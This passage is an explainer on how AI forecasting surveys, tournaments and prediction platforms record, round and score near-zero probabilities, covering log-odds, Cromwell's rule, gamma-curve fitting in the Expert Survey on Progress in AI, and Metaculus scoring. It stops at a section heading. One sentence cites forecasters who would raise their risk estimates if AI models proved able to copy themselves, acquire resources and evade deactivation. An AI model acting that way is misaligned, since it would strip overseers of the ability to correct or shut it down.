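# How forecasters and surveys treat near-zero probabilities for AI milestones

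## What is a near-zero probability, and how does it differ from zero?

A near-zero probability is a stated estimate, below about 1% and including 0%, of how likely an event is. Estimates from 1% to 10% count as low. Researchers and forecasting organisations have spent about a decade collecting estimates for AI milestones, which are achievements or consequences of AI defined well enough to ask about. These milestones range from contest results to human extinction, and many of the estimates are very small.

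In July 2025, AI systems reached one of these milestones, gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast better, had asked in 2022 when this would happen. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, while superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%. Both numbers are low, but neither is near zero. Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked so far were between about 2% and 25%, so claims about much smaller probabilities rest more on arithmetic and evidence from other fields than on a track record in AI.

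### Four forecasts of one milestone

Suppose four people in 2022 put the probability that AI will reach Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0%. Suppose also that a sponsor has promised $10 million to the makers of the first system to do it, but would rather keep the money.

| Stated probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) | Sponsor's expected loss | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
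| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 | $1,000,000 | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | $100,000 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 | $10,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity | $0 | infinite |

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). When p is small, the odds are almost equal to p. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, each step down the log-odds scale divides the odds by ten, so no finite number of steps reaches 0%. On a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are only 0.9 percentage points apart, and most readers would see a single dot. In log-odds they are about one step apart, roughly the same distance as between 10% and 1%.

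The expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, so it is ten times as large at 1% as at 0.1%. An insurer who priced cover for the prize at 0.1% when the true probability was 1% would collect a tenth of the expected loss.

Surprise is usually measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Gold in July 2025 would have been about as surprising to the 0.1% forecaster as ten heads in a row, and to the 1% forecaster as between six and seven. As evidence, the result favours the 1% forecaster over the 0.1% forecaster by ten to one. If the milestone had not arrived, the 0.1% forecaster would have gained almost nothing over the other, because they gave failure nearly equal probabilities, 99.9% and 99%.

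Small probabilities are hard to check. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) calls people calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the many independent events to which they give probability p happen. Suppose none of a hundred such events happens. The chance of that is 37% if the right probability for each was 1%, and 90% if it was 0.1%, so the result favours the smaller probability by only about 2.5 to 1.

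### When to subtract and when to divide

Whether the gap between 1% and 0.1% is small depends on the use someone makes of it.

The benefit of reducing a risk depends on the difference between the old and new probabilities. A precaution that cuts the sponsor's risk from 1% to 0.1% saves $90,000 in expectation, and so does one that cuts a 50% risk to 49.1%. If both precautions cost the same, the sponsor has no reason to prefer the tenfold cut.

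The ratio matters when comparing a risk with the cost of removing it. Full protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. If protection against a $10 million loss costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.5%, and the two forecasters would give opposite advice. If it costs $4 million, the threshold is 40%, and their disagreement does not affect the decision. For very large harms, the threshold can be well within the near-zero range. An event that would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, carries 8 million expected deaths at 1% and 800,000 at 0.1%. Rounding one probability to the other is then a large error, even though it may change only the last digit in a survey's summary table.

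Ratios also govern learning, and here 0% parts company with every other answer.

### Why evidence cannot move a zero

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a milestone M and a piece of evidence E:

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E \mid M)\,P(M) + P(E \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

In terms of odds, the same rule is that the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the milestone is coming than if it is not.

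Suppose that in 2024 an AI system falls just short of Olympiad gold. All four forecasters agree that this near miss had a 50% chance of happening if gold arrives by the end of 2025 and a 1% chance if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 50. The first forecaster's probability rises from 10% to 85%, and the second's from 1% to 34%. The third's odds rise from 1:999 to 50:999, or from 0.1% to 4.8%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the third forecaster's probability to 71%.

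The fourth forecaster's probability stays at 0. When P(M) is 0, the numerator is 0 whatever the evidence, and so is the result. The near miss doesn't change it, and neither would a hundred near misses. Strictly, even the gold medal wouldn't change it, though in practice the forecaster would drop the old number and start again, which amounts to admitting that it was never a real zero.

Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence" and proposed an extra requirement that, when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them be given probability zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* quotes the appeal as "think it possible you may be mistaken" and applies the rule to 100% as well as 0%. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* gives the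 reason in terms of log-odds. Both probabilities are infinite on that scale, so only infinitely strong evidence could move someone to either from a finite starting point.

Lindley's rule against assigning zero probability makes an exception for logic. Someone who has accurately calculated the millionth digit of π, for example, may assign zero probability to the other nine digits. According to Arbital, some people would apply the rule even to logical facts. Whether a machine will pass a certain test by a certain year is an empirical question, so the exception does not justify a 0% forecast.

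A forecaster can assign zero probability to a possibility without ever giving a forecast of 0%. In Lindley's example, a scientist is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from a process with an even chance of each. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one, because every rival account of the process had probability zero from the start and no data could raise that probability. A forecaster who is certain that AI scores rise by a fixed amount each year is in the same position. Lindley recommends working with the simple model but giving it a probability near one instead of exactly one, and being ready to abandon it when the data look wrong.

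*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives an example of a near-zero probability that evidence could raise. Karger, FRI's research director, described a project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, but said they would raise it to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That increase is only 0.9 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about ten. Evidence of the same strength would move someone from 25%, where the worried group stood, to 77%.

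### Where AI forecasts come from

Published AI forecasts come from surveys of researchers, from tournaments, and from open platforms and markets. A survey collects answers from many specialists, usually in one sitting and without later checking them against what happened. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some questionnaires define the ends of the probability scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% means certainty that the event "will never occur", though people who type 0 may not mean that.

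In a tournament, recruited forecasters answer many questions over weeks or months, revise their answers, and compete for prizes. A formula called a scoring rule grades their forecasts. Open platforms such as Metaculus take forecasts from anyone who signs up, and lately from software too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares AI bots with the best human forecasters on Metaculus, who were still ahead in May 2026. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

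The most important tournament for near-zero AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June through October 2022. Its designers knew the method had limits here. Months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

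The XPT had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other fields. FRI's publications give different splits between the two groups. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams, writing with FRI on biological risk, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and repeats those figures in a second post. Williams's figures are more likely to be right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters filled in the opening survey, which would be impossible if there were only 80. FRI recruited the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample.

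The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast privately, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that the two kinds had to argue with each other, and asked for new forecasts.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

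Everyone answered the core questions on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and some shorter-run questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a total of 59 questions and says that people typically spent dozens of hours on them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since counted 172, probably by treating each date and part as its own question. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts, because nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize.

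*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. If some forecasters in effect held a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise, that might explain a little of this result, but the recorded forecasts contain only a hint of such zeros. The median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, which evidence could still raise. The lowest recorded superforecaster answer was 0 at every stage, and a commenter on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wondered whether rounding had produced it.

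The group medians for 2100 show how much a comparison can depend on whether one subtracts or divides. The figures for pathogens come from Williams, and the rest come from Rodriguez and Harris.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (a tenth of humanity dies within five years), any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
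| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 1.0 | 84 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.4 | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |

In its announcement, FRI described the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and specified that it was measuring in percentage points. If their extinction estimates are compared as ratios instead, the groups disagree almost as much about nuclear war as about AI, and they disagree most about pathogens, where their estimates are only one percentage point apart but differ by a factor of 84. There is some reason to doubt that 84-fold gap, because only seven biorisk experts completed the closing survey it comes from, and FRI had kept the pathogen questions out of the team debates for fear of spreading dangerous ideas,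 so nobody had to defend an estimate to the other group. For asteroids and other natural causes, where past events can be counted from a long physical record, both groups estimated about 1 in 25,000.

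## How do surveys of AI researchers collect and round small probabilities?

Researchers spend about 15 minutes on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), compared with the dozens of hours typical of the XPT. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opens by asking for "current best guesses". The survey team then fits a curve to each person's guesses and publishes an average of the curves. This causes little distortion for milestones that most respondents think likely, but some small probabilities come out several times larger than the respondent stated. One version of the questions doesn't let respondents state a small probability at all.

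### From three answers to a curve

The method goes back to the first round, in 2016, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the fullest account of the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey covers 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving long-standing problems in mathematics (which the combined forecast put 27 years away at even odds). Other questions cover whole occupations and AI that outperforms humans at everything. For each milestone, the procedure runs as follows:

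1. The survey software assigns each person at random to one of two framings and keeps them in it throughout. In the fixed-years framing, people state the probability that the milestone will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they state how many years will pass before the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. Either way, the person ends up with three pairs, each made of a year and a probability.
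3. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to the three pairs.
4. At each future year they take the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities, with both framings mixed together. AI Impacts calls the result the aggregate forecast.

Step 1 removes half of the evidence about small probabilities, because respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing cannot report a probability below 10%, the lowest on offer. About 250 people considered each task in 2023, so roughly 125 could have typed 5%, 1% or 0%. Suppose someone given the fixed-probabilities framing answers 20, 50 and 100 years. A gamma curve fits those answers almost perfectly and gives a probability of about 2% at year 10. It would give the same 2% whether the person thought the probability at year 10 was 6% or one in a million, because their three answers would be the same.

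Between steps 2 and 3, the researchers clean the data. They drop answers in which the probability falls over time, because a milestone can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a preprint of the same paper that they also converted some typed text into numbers, so that "<20" became 20. Under that rule, if a respondent typed "<1" for something they thought had a one-in-a-million chance, their answer would be recorded as 1%.

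### How a stated 0% becomes 1.7%

The fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t s^{k-1}e^{-s/\theta}\,ds$$

Here k is the shape, which controls how slowly the curve starts, and θ is the scale, which stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The quantity inside the integral is positive for every s above zero, so F(t) is positive at every future date, however near. F(t) approaches 100% as t grows.

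A respondent in the fixed-years framing might give a milestone 0% by year 10, 10% by year 20 and 50% by year 50. The researchers use least squares to choose the shape k and scale θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. For this respondent, k is about 3 and θ is about 18.5 years.

| Year | Stated probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
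| 20 | 10% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.1% |

By the usual standards this is a good fit, since no point is off by more than two percentage points. But the curve replaces the respondent's 0% with odds of about 1 to 58, and if the respondent meant 0% literally, no evidence could have raised it. The curve also gives probabilities for dates that nobody asked about, such as 0.3% for year 5 and about 1 in 40,000 for year 1. These come from the shape of gamma curves and the answers about years 20 and 50.

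The 1.7% may be a reasonable estimate of what the respondent believed. Someone who expects a 10% chance by year 20 probably doesn't think the chance in the first ten years is exactly zero, and may have typed 0 as the nearest convenient number. But respondents who gave the same three answers would also be assigned 1.7% if they meant "impossible before year 10" or had one in 10,000 in mind.

How closely the fitted curve matches a 0% answer depends on the respondent's other answers. If all three answers are 0%, the fit can push the curve so far into the future that the probabilities for this century are almost zero. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its own site, found that for nearly any year, many of the fitted curves have values that a computer can't distinguish from 0 or 1.

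Adamczewski also criticizes the use of least squares. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit two points exactly but generally not three. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at any probability. When the fits were badly wrong, the worst-fitting point was always the one at 10% or 90%, not the one at 50%. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

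The proposed replacement is the log loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\,p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\,\right]$$

where p_i is the probability the respondent gave at point i and p̂_i is the fitted one. This rule punishes a miss near 0% or 100% more heavily than the same miss near 50%. It helps only a little in the example above. Refitting the curve with the log loss lowers the year-10 value from 1.7% to about 1%, at the price of a worse match at year 20, about 8% instead of the stated 10%. No gamma curve can do what the respondent asked, because none of them is zero at year 10. Adamczewski therefore also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

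These repairs hardly changed the aggregate forecast, which is reassuring for the survey's headline dates because they concern probabilities of 10% or more. The result is weaker evidence that small near-term aggregate probabilities were unaffected, because Adamczewski compared whole curves, on which a change from 0.5% to 1.5% is hard to see.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 with similar questions, point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that a gamma curve assumes the event will eventually happen, which respondents may not believe. ESPAI's organisers accept "never" as an answer in the fixed-probabilities framing, and in 2023 they replaced each "never" with 100,000,000 years. In the raw data, the median answer for when the automation of all occupations would be 90% likely to be feasible was 100 years, but the mean was about a million years.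 One "never" in every hundred answers would be enough to produce that mean. According to the preprint, the results did not depend on which huge number the researchers picked.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings are logically equivalent. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked when it will reach a 50% chance. But people answer differently depending on the framing. In 2023 ESPAI asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The 50% date was 17 years away among people given the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away among those given the fixed-years framing.

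The gap between the two framings has appeared in every round and on other questions too. For retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance by 2043. When the survey instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier, according to Adamczewski. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found timelines 57% shorter under the fixed-probabilities framing. Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so ESPAI's organisers weight them equally.

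On a gamma curve with a shape of 3, making every date twice as far off can cut the earliest probabilities by as much as a factor of eight, because the curve starts out rising roughly as the cube of time. If the respondent in the worked example had given the same probabilities for dates twice as far off, the fitted chance at year 10 would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. A change of framing alone could therefore have moved a near-term probability of 1% on an ESPAI curve several-fold.

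Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is described. Some respondents forecast the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. The combined 2023 forecasts reach 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. They note that the occupation questions came after questions about particular jobs, and that only the task question included an instruction to assume science would continue without major disruption.

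Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, wrote in its methodology *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run it again in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". That wording was still on the page in June 2026, so the 2023 figures remain the latest. The nearest thing to a newer ESPAI is a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 results. One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. As in ESPAI, a date for 50% doesn't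 show whether the chance for next year is 5% or 0.05%.

### The numbers people type

The raw answers to the fixed-years questions, which Adamczewski tabulated, show what respondents entered before anyone fitted a curve.

| Feasible for AI within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| All tasks, 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
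| All tasks, 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| All occupations, 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| All occupations, 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| All occupations, 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

At least half of the respondents who considered full automation of occupations within ten years answered 0%, and at least 15% answered 0% even for fifty years. The published forecast of a 10% chance by 2037 shows little of this because it is a mean. A minority of high answers pulls it well above the typical answer, which was 0% for 2033 and 2% for 2043.

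The numbers in the table are also strikingly round. Of the 18 percentiles and medians, 16 are multiples of five. The two exceptions, 2% and 4%, are both close to zero.

People round differently, so the same typed number can stand for different beliefs. Someone who rounds to the nearest 1% will type 0 for any probability below 0.5%. The cutoff is 2.5% for someone who rounds to the nearest 5%, and 5% for someone who rounds to the nearest 10%.

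| Habit | Beliefs behind a typed 0% | Smallest answer above zero | Beliefs behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | below 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Multiples of 5 | below 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Multiples of 10 | below 5% | 10% | 5% to 15% |

From the smallest answer above zero in each row, a reader can infer the person's belief to within a factor of three. A typed 0% allows no such estimate, because even the most careful of the three people would enter it for a chance of one in 300 or one in 300 million. The rounding error on a 0% is the smallest in the table in percentage points, but it is unlimited in log-odds.

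### Why the median keeps landing on 5%

ESPAI's best-known small numbers come from questions about human extinction, which respondents answer by typing a single probability, with no curve involved. In 2023 the organisers randomly assigned people to one of three wordings, all asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians, means and numbers of answers below come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues, and the shares come from the later version of the paper.

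| Cause in the question | Answers | Share giving 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability of extinction was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Rounding explains most of this difference. Few people answer 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. 47% did so for AI advances in general, and 51% for loss of control. The wording probably had some effect too, because the mean was also higher for loss of control, by more than chance would readily produce.

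Rounding can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016, which makes the answers look more stable than they were. Medians don't always fall on a multiple of five, however. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for the worst was 2%.

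A fair number of the extinction answers seem to have been near zero. The preprint gives the distance between the lower and upper quartiles (the answers that cut off the bottom and top quarters of respondents), which is 19, 29 and 19.9 percentage points for the three wordings in the table. Since people favour round numbers, the likeliest quartiles are 1% and 20% for the first wording, 1% and 30% for the second, and 0.1% and 20% for the third, the 100-year question. If that is right, about a quarter of those who answered the 100-year question put the risk at 0.1% or less, while the median answer was 5%.

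In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace thinks it unlikely that respondents unused to probabilities wrote 5% when they meant 0.01% or less. Someone with 0.0001% in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while nearly everyone who wrote 5% meant a tiny number. She is right about rounding, since someone who thinks in fives may turn 3% into 5% but would turn 0.0001% into 0%. Her argument does not rule out that respondents had no definite small number in mind and would have given a different answer if asked differently.

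Grace writes that it wouldn't surprise her if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. For example, if a quarter of all respondents typed 1% and every one of them meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by about a quarter of a percentage point and leave the median unchanged. The distinction can be ignored for the survey's purpose, which is to find out whether AI researchers in general take the risk seriously. However, the 0% and 1% answers don't show how small the sceptics think the risk is.

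### Reading a rounded answer as a range

Economists had already met this problem in surveys that ask people about their own futures. Much of their evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of events such as living to a certain age. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found strong evidence of rounding in these answers and objected to the usual practice of taking them at face value. They proposed treating each answer as an interval and using the person's other answers to set its width, reasoning that people have rounding habits that show up across many questions.

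A respondent's other answers can suggest how much they rounded a 0%. Someone whose other answers are 20, 50, 70 and 100 seems to round to the nearest ten, so their 0% could mean anything from 0% to 5%. Someone whose other answers are 3, 12, 50 and 98 evidently uses single percentage points, so their 0% more likely means something under 0.5%.

Manski and Molinari later developed the idea with Pamela Giustinelli in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the health and retirement study* (2022), using answers from 2002 to 2014. They found that a person's rounding pattern was quite stable from one wave of the survey to the next, as the method requires. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5% did the opposite. A typical member of the larger group might answer 30, 50 or 70 in the middle but distinguish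 1 from 2 or 5 near the bottom. People also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5.

Based on these findings, Giustinelli and colleagues use a two-stage procedure. They first infer how coarsely each person rounds, separately for each subject area and each part of the scale. They then replace each answer with the range of beliefs that the person would have rounded to it. Splitting the scale matters for small probabilities. If the person who answered 20, 50, 70 and 100 had also answered 2 to another question, a method that assumed one level of rounding per person would have to treat the 50 as exact to the percentage point. When rounding is inferred separately for each part of the scale, the 2 changes only how answers near the ends are interpreted. It narrows the range assigned to a 0%, while the 50 is still treated as a rough answer.

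This method could be applied to ESPAI. In 2023 the average respondent answered six or seven milestone questions with three numbers each, so a person in the fixed-years framing gave about 19 probabilities, enough to show how they round. Grace and colleagues and Adamczewski both fit curves to the numbers as typed instead. Intervals would also provide a check on those curves. In the worked example, the fitted 1.7% at year 10 is consistent with an answer of 0% if the respondent rounds low probabilities to the nearest five or ten, but not if they round them to whole numbers, because their belief should then be below 0.5%.

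Results about older Americans may not carry over to AI researchers, who are younger and more used to numbers. Giustinelli and colleagues found that rounding differed between questions about personal health, personal finances and the wider economy, so it might differ again for a subject as unfamiliar as the automation of all labour. Also, unless respondents type decimals, the finest rounding the method can detect is to whole percentages. The narrowest range it can then assign to a 0% answer is 0% to 0.5%, however much data it has on respondents' rounding habits.

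## What do forecasting platforms, markets and scoring rules do to forecasts below 1%?

Respondents to ESPAI's fixed-years questions can enter any percentage, and nobody scores their answers later. Forecasting sites limit which small numbers people can enter, and a score or market price determines what people gain by choosing one small number over another. Either the entry limits or these incentives can leave a published figure ten times too high.

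### The lowest number each site accepts

People state probabilities directly on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* and Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explain how each site scores forecasts. Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket are markets. Manifold uses play money, and the other two use real money. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 3 cents stands for about 3%, and the smallest price step sets the lowest probability traders can express. Polymarket's *Place Orders* lists steps from 10 cents down to a hundredth of a cent, and the exchange rejects any order priced between steps.

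| Site | Lowest forecast or price | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 0.1% | Scores could otherwise be infinitely negative |
| Good Judgment Open | 0% | No limit to explain |
| Manifold | 1%, for limit orders (offers to trade at a stated price) and for a new market's starting probability | None |
| Polymarket | 0.01% in markets with the finest step, higher in others | None |
| Kalshi | 1% to 0.01%, depending on the market | Near zero, small price differences are large relative changes in probability |

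According to Polymarket's *Market Channel*, a market's price step changes, for example from one cent to a tenth of a cent, when the price drops below 4 cents or rises above 96. Kalshi uses its finest step, a hundredth of a cent, for very low and very high prices on combination contracts, which depend on several events at once. Small steps are especially useful for these contracts because three independent events with a 10% chance each have only a 0.1% chance of all happening.

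Platforms began allowing forecasts in steps smaller than one percentage point fairly recently. Metaculus introduced decimal forecasts, from 0.1% to 99.9%, in January 2023 (christian, 2023). Kalshi priced every market in one-cent steps before moving to finer ones, which it said would make prices more accurate near 0% and 100%.

Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1%, which is too high a minimum for some AI forecasts. The median XPT superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million, a thousandth of that minimum. Metaculus's community forecast is a median of its users' forecasts, so it would show 0.1% even if every user agreed with that superforecaster.

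### What a factor of ten costs

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and dropping the minus sign turns it into a penalty. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

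Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster states q. On average, the mistake adds the following to the penalty that a forecast of p would have earned:

$$\text{Brier: } (q-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: } p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

| True probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
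| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds the same tiny expected penalty as forecasting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about 40 times as much as the second. The log score's penalty also depends on the direction of the error, with a tenfold understatement of a 1% risk adding about twice as much as a tenfold overstatement of a 0.1% risk.

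The choice of scoring rule matters to a forecaster who can't decide between 1% and 0.1%. Under the Brier score, 1% is the better forecast if the true probability is above 0.55%, the midpoint. Under the log score, 1% is already better at 0.4%.

The figures in the table are averages, and few forecasters answer enough questions for their own results to come close to them. In an example from Metaculus, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't, so one event that fails to happen cancels the gains from about 250 that do. The same arithmetic applies to lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1%, with the outcomes reversed. Someone who answers thirty questions about events with a true chance of 1% will most likely see none of them happen, and so will score slightly better with forecasts of 0.1% than with forecasts of 1%.

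If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, the log penalty is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One such miss would make the forecaster's average infinitely bad, however good the rest of the record. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is only 1. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 0% instead of 0.1% raises the Brier penalty by an average of a millionth of a point.

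A forecaster graded by the Brier score therefore has little reason to avoid a forecast of zero. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament from which Good Judgment Open grew. Of these forecasts, 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers had to change those to 1% and 99% before they could apply the log score.

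Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm, and its 0.1% floor keeps them finite. Its Baseline score converts the log score into points, and for a yes-or-no question the conversion is

$$\text{Baseline} = 100 \times (1+\log_2 p)$$

where p is the probability the user gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 points either way. If an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecast of 0.1% earns 99.9 points and a forecast of 1% earns 98.6. If it does happen, they score −897 and −564. By going ten times lower, a user stands to gain 1.3 points and to lose about 330.

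The floor barely affects a forecaster's score. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and enters 0.1% loses about a seventh of a point on average. But the floor does harm readers, because they can't tell that forecast from a sincere 0.1%.

On questions about when something will happen, the penalty for missing an event also depends on when it happens. Metaculus averages each score over the question's whole planned life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Suppose a user keeps a forecast of 0.1% on a ten-year question about an AI milestone, and the milestone arrives after one year. The score is −897 for one year and 0 for nine, an average of about −90. Metaculus explains that without this rule, users could game such questions by forecasting nearly 100% at first, when the only possible resolution is "yes", and lowering their forecasts later.

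### Why a one-in-a-thousand event can trade at 3 cents

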